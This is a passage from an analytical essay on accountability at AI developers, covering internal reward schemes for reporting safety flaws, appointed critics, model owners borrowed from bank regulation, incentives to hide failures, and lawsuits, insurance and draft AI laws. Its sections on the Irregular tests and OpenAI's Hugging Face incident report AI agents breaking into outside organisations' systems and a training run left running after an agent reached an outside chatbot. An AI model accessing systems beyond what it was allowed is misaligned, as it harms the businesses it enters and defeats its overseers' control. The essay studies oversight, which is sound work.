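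OpenAI also has a general channel for raising concerns, including an anonymous line. Under its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the company aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but it sets no such timetable for safety concerns. For these, its compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and tells the reporter when the review is over. This approach is sensible where colleagues honestly disagree about a risk, but it also means that a report can go through the whole process without anybody answering its argument.

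Neither of OpenAI's channels offers a reward. As of early December 2026, no frontier developer is publicly known to tie employees' pay or promotion to the failures they report. Some may do so informally, since a researcher who discovers an alarming behaviour can become well known by publishing a paper about it, but an engineer who finds a badly configured network has no such opportunity. A developer could correct this by asking candidates for promotion to describe the most important problem they have found, and giving that answer as much weight as the products they have launched.

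### Planted faults, floods of reports and other objections

An old objection to paying people to find problems is that they will create them. In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi paid residents for each rat's tail they handed in. According to the historian Michael Vann, officials soon noticed live rats without tails and discovered that people were breeding rats for the reward. Similarly, a programmer could introduce a flaw and ask a friend to report it.

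The temptation to plant a flaw and claim the reward for finding it depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose an engineer would lose a job worth $500,000 to her if the company traced the flaw to her. If the chance of that is 10%, she would need a reward of more than $50,000 to come out ahead. If it is 1%, she would need more than $5,000. The chance is probably above 10% for ordinary code, because companies record who wrote each line. It may be far lower for a model's behaviour, which can come from a few examples among billions in the training data. Developers should therefore refuse to pay anyone for finding a problem they introduced, and should keep staff rewards modest where they cannot establish a problem's origin.

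A stricter version of the rule would do harm, because people who could lose money or standing by admitting their own mistakes would hide them, and their own mistakes are often the ones they notice first. One compromise, based on the aviation system, is to spare people punishment if they promptly disclose an honest mistake, but not to pay them more when the mistake is serious. Similarly, the SEC can reduce the award of someone who took part in the wrongdoing, and its award calculations exclude penalties for conduct that the person directed, planned or began.

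People might also delay reporting a finding until it is worth more. OpenAI's 30% bonus for flaws in newly launched features is sensible for outsiders, who cannot test a feature before launch. A company that offered staff the same bonus would be paying them to wait. Someone with a $10,000 finding would gain on average by holding it for a $13,000 payment after the launch, as long as the chance of somebody else reporting it first was below 23%. Staff rewards should instead be highest before release, when the problem is easiest to fix and has harmed nobody. The SEC also reduces awards for unreasonable delay in reporting.

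Insiders can also abuse a reward scheme by taking credit for other people's findings. In 2022 HackerOne dismissed an employee after finding that he had read flaw reports from outside researchers and submitted the flaws to customers as his own to collect the bounties. People who receive reports should therefore be ineligible for the rewards, and each reporter should get dated proof of what they submitted.

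Another worry is that money will displace staff's sense of duty. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) gave students 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students who received no payment for correct answers got about 28 right on average, those who received a tiny sum for each one got about 23, and those who received larger sums got about 34. People may take a small payment as a sign that their effort is worth little. If that applies here, paying $500 for finding a flaw that exposes someone's private conversations could be worse than sincere thanks.

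The evidence on whistleblowing is more encouraging. In a laboratory experiment by Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), financial rewards made participants much more likely to report wrongdoing and did not substantially weaken the motives that came from other people's approval or disapproval. Participants in an experiment risk little, so this cannot settle how an engineer would feel about her colleagues' reactions. Together, the two studies suggest that a company should either pay a sum people regard as serious or offer recognition without money.

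Rewards can also bring in more reports than anyone can read. The developers of curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable reports, many of them written with AI. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said the share of reports describing a real flaw had fallen from more than 15% to below 5%. If each report takes three hours to check, the time needed to find each real flaw rose from less than 20 hours to more than 60. The SEC also received more than 14,000 tips from just two people in the year to September 2024.

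Most schemes can discourage weak reports. OpenAI's 15% bonus rewards clear evidence, and a company could stop reading reports from people who repeatedly send worthless ones. Employees are less likely to send many weak reports, because their colleagues know who they are. But strict rules also exclude honest people with weak evidence. An engineer who has seen a model do something strange once, and cannot make it happen again, may have found a serious problem. A company therefore also needs a reporting route that, like the aviation system, requires no proof and pays nothing.

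Even when reports are genuine, payments can draw researchers towards minor flaws. A researcher who can find a $250 flaw in two hours earns $125 an hour. Suppose that searching for a serious flaw takes her 200 hours and succeeds half the time. The search would be a better use of her time only if the payment exceeded $50,000, but the maximum for an ordinary finding in OpenAI's safety scheme is $7,500. Payment by severity has to rise steeply enough to cover the failed attempts. Otherwise, a company will collect many minor faults and may take the number of reports as a sign of thorough searching.

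The manager of a product that is about to launch has a reason to call every fault minor, so the people who judge severity should work for someone else. A reporter who disagrees with their judgement should be able to appeal to a person outside the product's management. A developer that already has evaluators from METR or Apollo Research working inside the company could ask them to hear appeals. Independent judges would also help staff predict whether they would receive a reward, which would make them more willing to report problems.

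### Appointed critics

Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the rest of the group, as a cheaper way to get criticism. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared groups in which one member sincerely held a minority view with groups in which the researchers had openly told a member to argue for it. They tried three versions of the advocate role, including one in which the others knew that the advocate also believed the position. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any kind of advocate.

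In a related experiment the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate led people to think of more reasons for the view they already held. This is probably because people hear an assigned objection as a performance. They do not expect to change the advocate's mind, and the advocate risks nothing by speaking. When a colleague takes a risk by objecting, others are more likely to wonder whether she has seen something they missed.

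These were short discussions among people with nothing at stake, so they are weak evidence of how much better a real dissenter would do in a release meeting. The participants were also arguing, whereas a red-teamer at an AI company can break into a system and show colleagues the result, which is persuasive whoever assigned the work. Despite their doubts about critics without influence, Kroll and colleagues recommend giving people responsibility for questioning safety claims. They mention a study in which a sociologist was especially valuable in that role.

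The experiments suggest that a company should look for staff who already disagree and reward them for explaining why. Before a release meeting, it could privately ask every tester whether they would delay the launch, then invite the most worried one to speak. In September, OpenAI's researchers raised concerns without such an invitation, and those concerns stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. When the objector is overruled, Barkett and colleagues propose that companies record the safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it to people outside the chain of command of those who want the launch. A written answer costs far less than a bounty, shows the objector that somebody has considered the argument, and leaves a record of who decided to go ahead.

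## Making a model's owner answerable for how it performs after release

A record of who approved a release is of little use if nobody can later make that person explain the decision. By the time a fault appears, the people who built and launched the model may be working on its successor.

People often use responsibility, accountability and liability interchangeably, but a company can have one without the others. An engineer is responsible for a sandbox if it is her job to keep it sealed. The head of evaluations is accountable for it if she must explain a failure to somebody who can question her, judge her answer and impose a consequence, which is roughly how the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability in 2007. The company is legally liable if a court can make it compensate a business that its model attacked. An engineer may therefore be responsible for the sandbox though nobody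 checks her work, and a company may pay a large settlement while everyone who made the decisions keeps their bonus.

### How an accountability gap opens

An accountability gap exists when a safeguard can fail and no one has to explain the failure or bear a consequence. The gap often arises innocently, through what the political theorist Dennis Thompson in 1980 called the problem of many hands. Suppose a contractor builds a test environment, a security engineer approves its network settings, an evaluation team chooses the tests and a manager sets the timetable. If a model gets out, each may have a truthful explanation: the contractor followed the specification, the engineer approved what he saw, the team assumed somebody had sealed the environment, and the manager heard no concerns.

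In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described three other barriers to accountability in computing. Programmers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and companies own software while refusing liability for it. AI agents make it easier to blame the computer because they can do harmful things that nobody told them to do. Kroll and colleagues add that some approaches to AI safety shift responsibility onto front-line developers and customers.

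When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had limited control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator's blame protects the reputation of the system and its makers. An AI company could easily create such a position. If a reviewer has 30 minutes to judge an alert, after dozens of false ones, and dismisses the one that matters, she is the obvious person to blame, even though somebody else decided how many reviewers to hire.

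### Who answered for the Uber death

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber employee in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, concluded in November 2019 that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. The board attributed all three failings to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of automated-vehicle tests and found that Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk was a factor.

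Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. A county prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging the company. In 2020 a different prosecutor charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The case only partly fits Elish's idea. Vasquez was not blameless, since the board listed her conduct first among the causes of the crash. Uber also suffered, because it had to suspend its tests and later sold its self-driving business. But a few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Nobody faced charges over that decision or over the supervision that the board criticised.

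### Who answered for the tests run by Irregular

In May 2026, models from four AI developers entered other organisations' systems during tests run by the security startup Irregular. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta blamed Irregular and promised a full retrospective once it had the facts. Anthropic, by contrast, accepted a share of the fault by describing a misunderstanding between itself and its evaluation partner.

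Google answered to fewer people because it did not publicly disclose its model's three break-ins until the Wall Street Journal reported them in September. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea* reports that Google told the Guardian it had not thought a public statement necessary because the companies had suffered no damage. But Google had notified the authorities and made sure that the three businesses knew, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

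Irregular confirmed that all four developers' cases involved the same issue, and said it had told them in late July and had since fixed the known problems on its side. In August it declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer Martin's questions about whether any victim was considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch.

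Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that a single misconfigured test environment was a problem of how companies manage suppliers. This fairly describes the accountability problem. The developers chose the contractor, Irregular, and supplied the models that broke in, but none of the reported statements identified an employee responsible for checking that Irregular's tests were sealed.

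### The model owner in banking

American bank regulators tackled a similar problem in 2011. Banks use mathematical models to approve loans, set prices and estimate losses, and a bad model can go on costing money long after its designers have moved to other work. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually known as SR 11-7. It gives each model an owner, who has "ultimate accountability for model use and performance" within the bank's policies. Business units generally bear the risk of the models they use, so the people who profit from a model also answer for it.

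Both the owner and validators judge the model. The validators, who should have no stake in whether it passes, check that its design makes sense, that it keeps working in use and that its predictions match what happens. The OCC (2011) called these checks evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis. Under SR 11-7, validators also need competence, good incentives and enough influence to get a model changed.

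A bank that hired outsiders for this work was still expected to agree the scope in writing and to name an employee who could understand the results, confirm that the contractor had finished and follow up on any problems. Under a similar rule, Meta or Google would have had a named employee responsible for confirming that Irregular's test environment had no internet access.

In April 2026, banking regulators replaced SR 11-7, their earlier guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not apply to generative AI or AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, and it sets no enforceable standards, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of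 Risk Management Models*. Banks can still apply the principles of SR 11-7 to a chatbot, but the new guidance does not call for this.

Naming an owner and a validator does not guarantee that either will do the job. In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 appeared, a JPMorgan trading unit that was exceeding its risk limits adopted a new model, which cut its measured risk from $132 million to $66 million. The unit's managers wanted the model because it lowered this figure. The bank's reviewers approved it although staff ran it through spreadsheets that they updated by hand. The unit did not complete the improvements that the reviewers had requested, and the reviewers did not make it do so. JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on the unit's trades that year.

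### What an owner does after release

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions and makes its head of online services the model's owner. Before the launch, she and an independent validator agree on limits for the assistant's performance. It should refer customers with certain symptoms to a pharmacist, and tests suggest that it fails to do so in two of every 1,000 such conversations. The owner agrees to act if that rate rises significantly.

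She then has to watch for drift, an unintended change in the model's performance. Drift can happen when customers ask about a new medicine or the developer updates the underlying model. Each week the validator's team picks 5,000 customer conversations at random and checks them. The validator chooses the sample because the owner has a reason to prefer easy conversations.

At the original rate, the team should find about 10 failures a week, though some weeks will be higher by chance. An alarm set at 17 failures a week will give one or two false alarms a year. If the true failure rate doubles, it will go off in the first week 78% of the time, and within two weeks 95% of the time. Setting the alarm at 20 failures would cut false alarms to about one every five or six years, but would detect a doubling in the first week only 53% of the time. The owner and the validator should choose the number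 before the launch, because afterwards the owner will have a reason to prefer 20.

When the count passes the limit, the owner reports the breach to the validator and to an executive outside her department. She gives the date it started and estimates how many customers it may have affected. If she cannot quickly explain and correct the problem, she withdraws the assistant and sends customers to pharmacists until the validator agrees that it can return. She needs the authority to do this without asking the sales director, and the chain needs enough pharmacists to handle the questions. Otherwise withdrawal will always seem too disruptive.

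Authority to stop a model also matters before release. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California's lawsuit over OpenAI's loss of control of its agents describes a training run on 20 September 2026 in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI noticed within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours before reviewers intervened. If that is true, OpenAI detected the problem quickly, but nobody had both the authority and the willingness to stop the run immediately.

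The assistant's owner at the pharmacy controls its instructions and can see its conversations, while the developer controls the underlying model and learns from many customers. Each company therefore needs its own model owner, and their contract should require each to report failures to the other. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot withdraw it, so the model's owner can answer only for the decision to publish and for warning users about faults.

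### Personal accountability for British bankers

Britain makes senior bank managers answerable to regulators as well as within their company. It created the Senior Managers Regime after the 2008 financial crisis, and the regime has applied to banks since March 2016. Banks must give regulators a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If a bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban her, but only if they show that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally wanted managers to have to prove that they had taken such steps, but it dropped this requirement before it took effect.

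The most relevant case for AI is one in which a regulator held an executive responsible for checking that a supplier was ready. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system and locked many of them out. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), one of Britain's two main bank regulators, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after finding that he had not done enough to make sure that the system's supplier was ready to run it.

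The evidence that the regime improves behaviour is encouraging but weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the PRA, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought it had a positive effect on individual behaviour, but they were answering their own regulator. Fines have been rare, which could mean that managers have become more careful or that regulators seldom pursue them.

Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when some managers were personally liable for their banks' debts. New laws protected wives' property from their husbands' creditors, so bankers who married after the change had less to lose than those who married before. Banks run by the later group borrowed more, suffered larger losses afterwards, and were more likely to keep renewing bad loans, which delays admitting losses. Personal liability seems to have discouraged both recklessness and concealment,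 though these bankers stood to lose family wealth rather than just a bonus.

### When hiding a failure is cheaper

A penalty for failure can also give an owner a reason to hide it. Suppose that she expects a bonus of 100. If she discloses a serious failure, she loses 40 of it. If she hides the failure and the company finds out, she loses all 100, but she puts the chance of that at 30%. Disclosing costs her 40 and hiding costs her 30 on average, so hiding is cheaper. She does better by disclosing only if:

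penalty for disclosing < chance of getting caught × penalty for hiding

If the company cuts the penalty for disclosing to 10, she does better by disclosing. If it leaves that penalty at 40 but raises the chance of catching her to 50%, she would lose 50 on average by hiding, so she also does better by disclosing. The company can also increase the penalty for hiding. If she would lose her job as well as her bonus, and values the two together at 150, she would lose 45 on average by hiding even at a 30% chance of discovery, which is more than the 40 she would lose by disclosing.

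A low penalty for disclosed failures weakens the owner's incentive to prevent them. Suppose that careful monitoring lowers the chance of a serious failure from 20% to 5%, and takes effort that the owner values at 3. Monitoring is worth the effort only if she expects to lose more than 20 from a failure, since 15% of 20 is 3. With a penalty of 10, she will report failures but not work hard to avoid them. With a penalty of 40, she will hide failures, because she loses only 30 on average by hiding one, but she will still monitor carefully, because 30 is more than 20. If the chance of getting caught stays at 30%, only a penalty between 20 and 30 makes her both careful and honest. Raising that chance to 50% widens the range to 20–50, so better detection lets a company punish failure more heavily without encouraging concealment.

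Deferred pay, which a company holds back for some years and can cancel, gives hidden failures more time to come to light. If a hidden failure has a 10% chance of surfacing each year, the chance that it surfaces is 34% over four years, 41% over five and 52% over seven. In the original example, deferring a bonus for five years would be just enough to make disclosure the better choice. In October 2025 British regulators shortened the minimum deferral period for the most senior bankers from seven years to four, which in this example would make hiding the better choice again.

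The largest deductions from deferred pay should be for concealment, including falsifying records and pressuring others to stay quiet. Neglecting agreed checks should bring a smaller deduction. That deduction must stay below what an owner would expect to lose by hiding the neglect, or careless owners will hide it. An owner who did the checks and promptly disclosed a failure should lose little or nothing, on the same principle as no-fault reporting in aviation.

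A company could also misuse the power to cancel pay. OpenAI once put departing employees' earned equity at risk if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. Someone outside management should decide whether an owner concealed a failure, and the rules should state that nobody can lose pay for raising a concern.

### What outsiders can require

A model's owner who answers only to her company's executives is in a weak position if they want to keep a failure quiet. Governments, courts and outside evaluators can also hold the company accountable.

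| Measure | What it involves | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general models | Developers of the most capable models assess serious risks and report serious incidents | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies monitor systems in use, then correct or withdraw faulty ones | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Outside audits of frontier developers | Enacted; some federal proposals would override it |
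| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside the company | By agreement with each developer |
| Lawsuits against OpenAI | Courts decide whether the company broke the law | Three filed since late September; allegations unproven |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers must insure against catastrophic harm | Proposal |
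| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Federal audits and reporting replace some state rules | Private draft; Anthropic has promised changes |

The EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, come closest to the banking model. Companies that sell these systems will have to collect data on how they perform for as long as they are in use, and normally report a serious incident within 15 days. They will also have to set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. These duties cover much of what the pharmacy's owner does, but EU lawmakers have postponed them. The duties that already apply to frontier developers fall on the company, not on a named manager.

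Audits like those in Illinois raise the question of who chooses and pays the auditor. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah lawmakers are considering the same question. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied this question in a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

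Pollution is much easier to recheck than an AI developer's safeguards, so the same reform might work less well for AI. On the panel Keith describes, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued that lawmakers first have to define what an AI audit would measure.

Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It includes an external auditor, but no court can enforce it. A company that publicly broke its promise would suffer some embarrassment, and consumer regulators might choose to bring a case against it for deception. An accord also helps a safety team that wants a budget for internal controls, since executives have already agreed to them in public.

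The evaluators from METR, Apollo Research and other groups who now work inside OpenAI may do more to raise the chance of detecting a hidden failure. A higher chance of detection is one of the changes that make honesty the better choice for a model's owner. But the evaluators work there by agreement and cannot stop a release, so they can find a failure but cannot make anyone answer for it.

### Lawsuits and insurance

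Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September over the Hugging Face incident, alleging that the company broke California's computer crime law. LASST also relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars a company that developed or used an AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

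The California law removes the excuse that Nissenbaum described as blaming the computer, but defendants can still dispute whether their AI caused the harm and whether they could have foreseen it. LASST must also show that OpenAI accessed the systems "knowingly", which is difficult if OpenAI's staff only learned afterwards what the agents had done. Hugging Face is not a party to the case, and LASST's claim to be an injured party rests on the staff time and resources it spent on the incident, as Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* explains.

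Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI soon afterwards and named its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The state wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. That would let outsiders delay new models, which the embedded evaluators cannot do.

California's own suit, filed on 16 November, seeks an injunction and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the two entities would owe $400,000 in total, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently, but the injunction is likely to matter more than the penalties.

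Lawsuits can also discourage disclosure. California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents while telling investigators there had been more than 80. Some of those it left out of its public reports may have been minor or still under review. A company that sees its rivals' published reports quoted in complaints has a reason to publish less. Courts and lawmakers could offset this by reducing penalties for prompt disclosure, as the SEC can do for companies that report their own misconduct.

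Liability works badly when the harm would exceed everything a company owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. Its owners therefore have a financial reason to spend no more than $1 billion to remove the risk, a tenth of what removing it would be worth to society. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". The problem is greater for a contractor such as Irregular, which raised $80 million last year, according to Griffin and Metz. A court could easily order damages much larger than that.

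Compulsory insurance might reduce the problem. If the developer had to buy $500 billion of cover, the premium would have to be at least $5 billion to match the expected claims. A discount for better safeguards would give it a reason to improve them. But an insured company has less to lose from an accident and so less reason to prevent one, an effect economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to make its customers safer outweigh this effect. Insurers have sometimes achieved this by inspecting customers, paying for safety research or refusing cover. In other cases they have set premiums too low in order to win business, or encouraged customers to meet requirements only on paper and hide information.

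Trout concludes that the market is unlikely to produce useful insurance for frontier AI by itself. He prefers a narrow legal requirement for a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it owns alone, since the developer would still bear the risk. Trout works for an AI insurer but reports that it did not fund the research. Pricing is a harder problem, because nobody has the accident records needed to calculate a fair premium. An insurer that sets the wrong price would reward the wrong safeguards, and few insurers could pay a $500 billion claim.

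### The draft bill that would limit state rules

Much of this outside accountability depends on state law, which Congress could override. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been sharing with lawmakers. The bill would strengthen accountability in some ways, such as by requiring developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to notify it within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the pay did not depend on the results. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this condition is not enough, because an auditor can also hope to be hired again.

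The bill would override state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, probably including the Illinois audits. Only the Commerce Department could ask to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed an imminent danger of harm above the threshold in California's SB 53. Wiblin adds that such an order would expire after 45 days and that the government would have to prove its case again to renew it.

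Anthropic told AFP that the bill lets the government block dangerous deployments and requires independent evaluation. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* notes that the company argued in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law, so the dispute is partly about whether this law would be strong enough. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the House's FRONTIER Act, particularly on emergency shutdowns. He was also cautious about a broad shutdown power because a hostile president could use it against a company he disliked, according to *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by Zvi Mowshowitz. The Trump administration had already forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

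Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general ask the same court for an order. This would keep the judge as a check on political misuse without relying on one department. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the section on state rules, but Wiblin says the changes would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, not halt a model themselves.

A Senate draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). An early House draft, which led to the FRONTIER Act, would have required licensed auditors to check developers every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

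Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican co-author, still hopes to pass the summer's version before the new Congress meets on 3 January. He has not signed on to the rewrite that would spare stricter state laws. The three speakers on the panel that Keith covered disagreed about how far a federal law should override state rules. None expected Congress to pass a comprehensive law soon, and two doubted that it would do so within a year.
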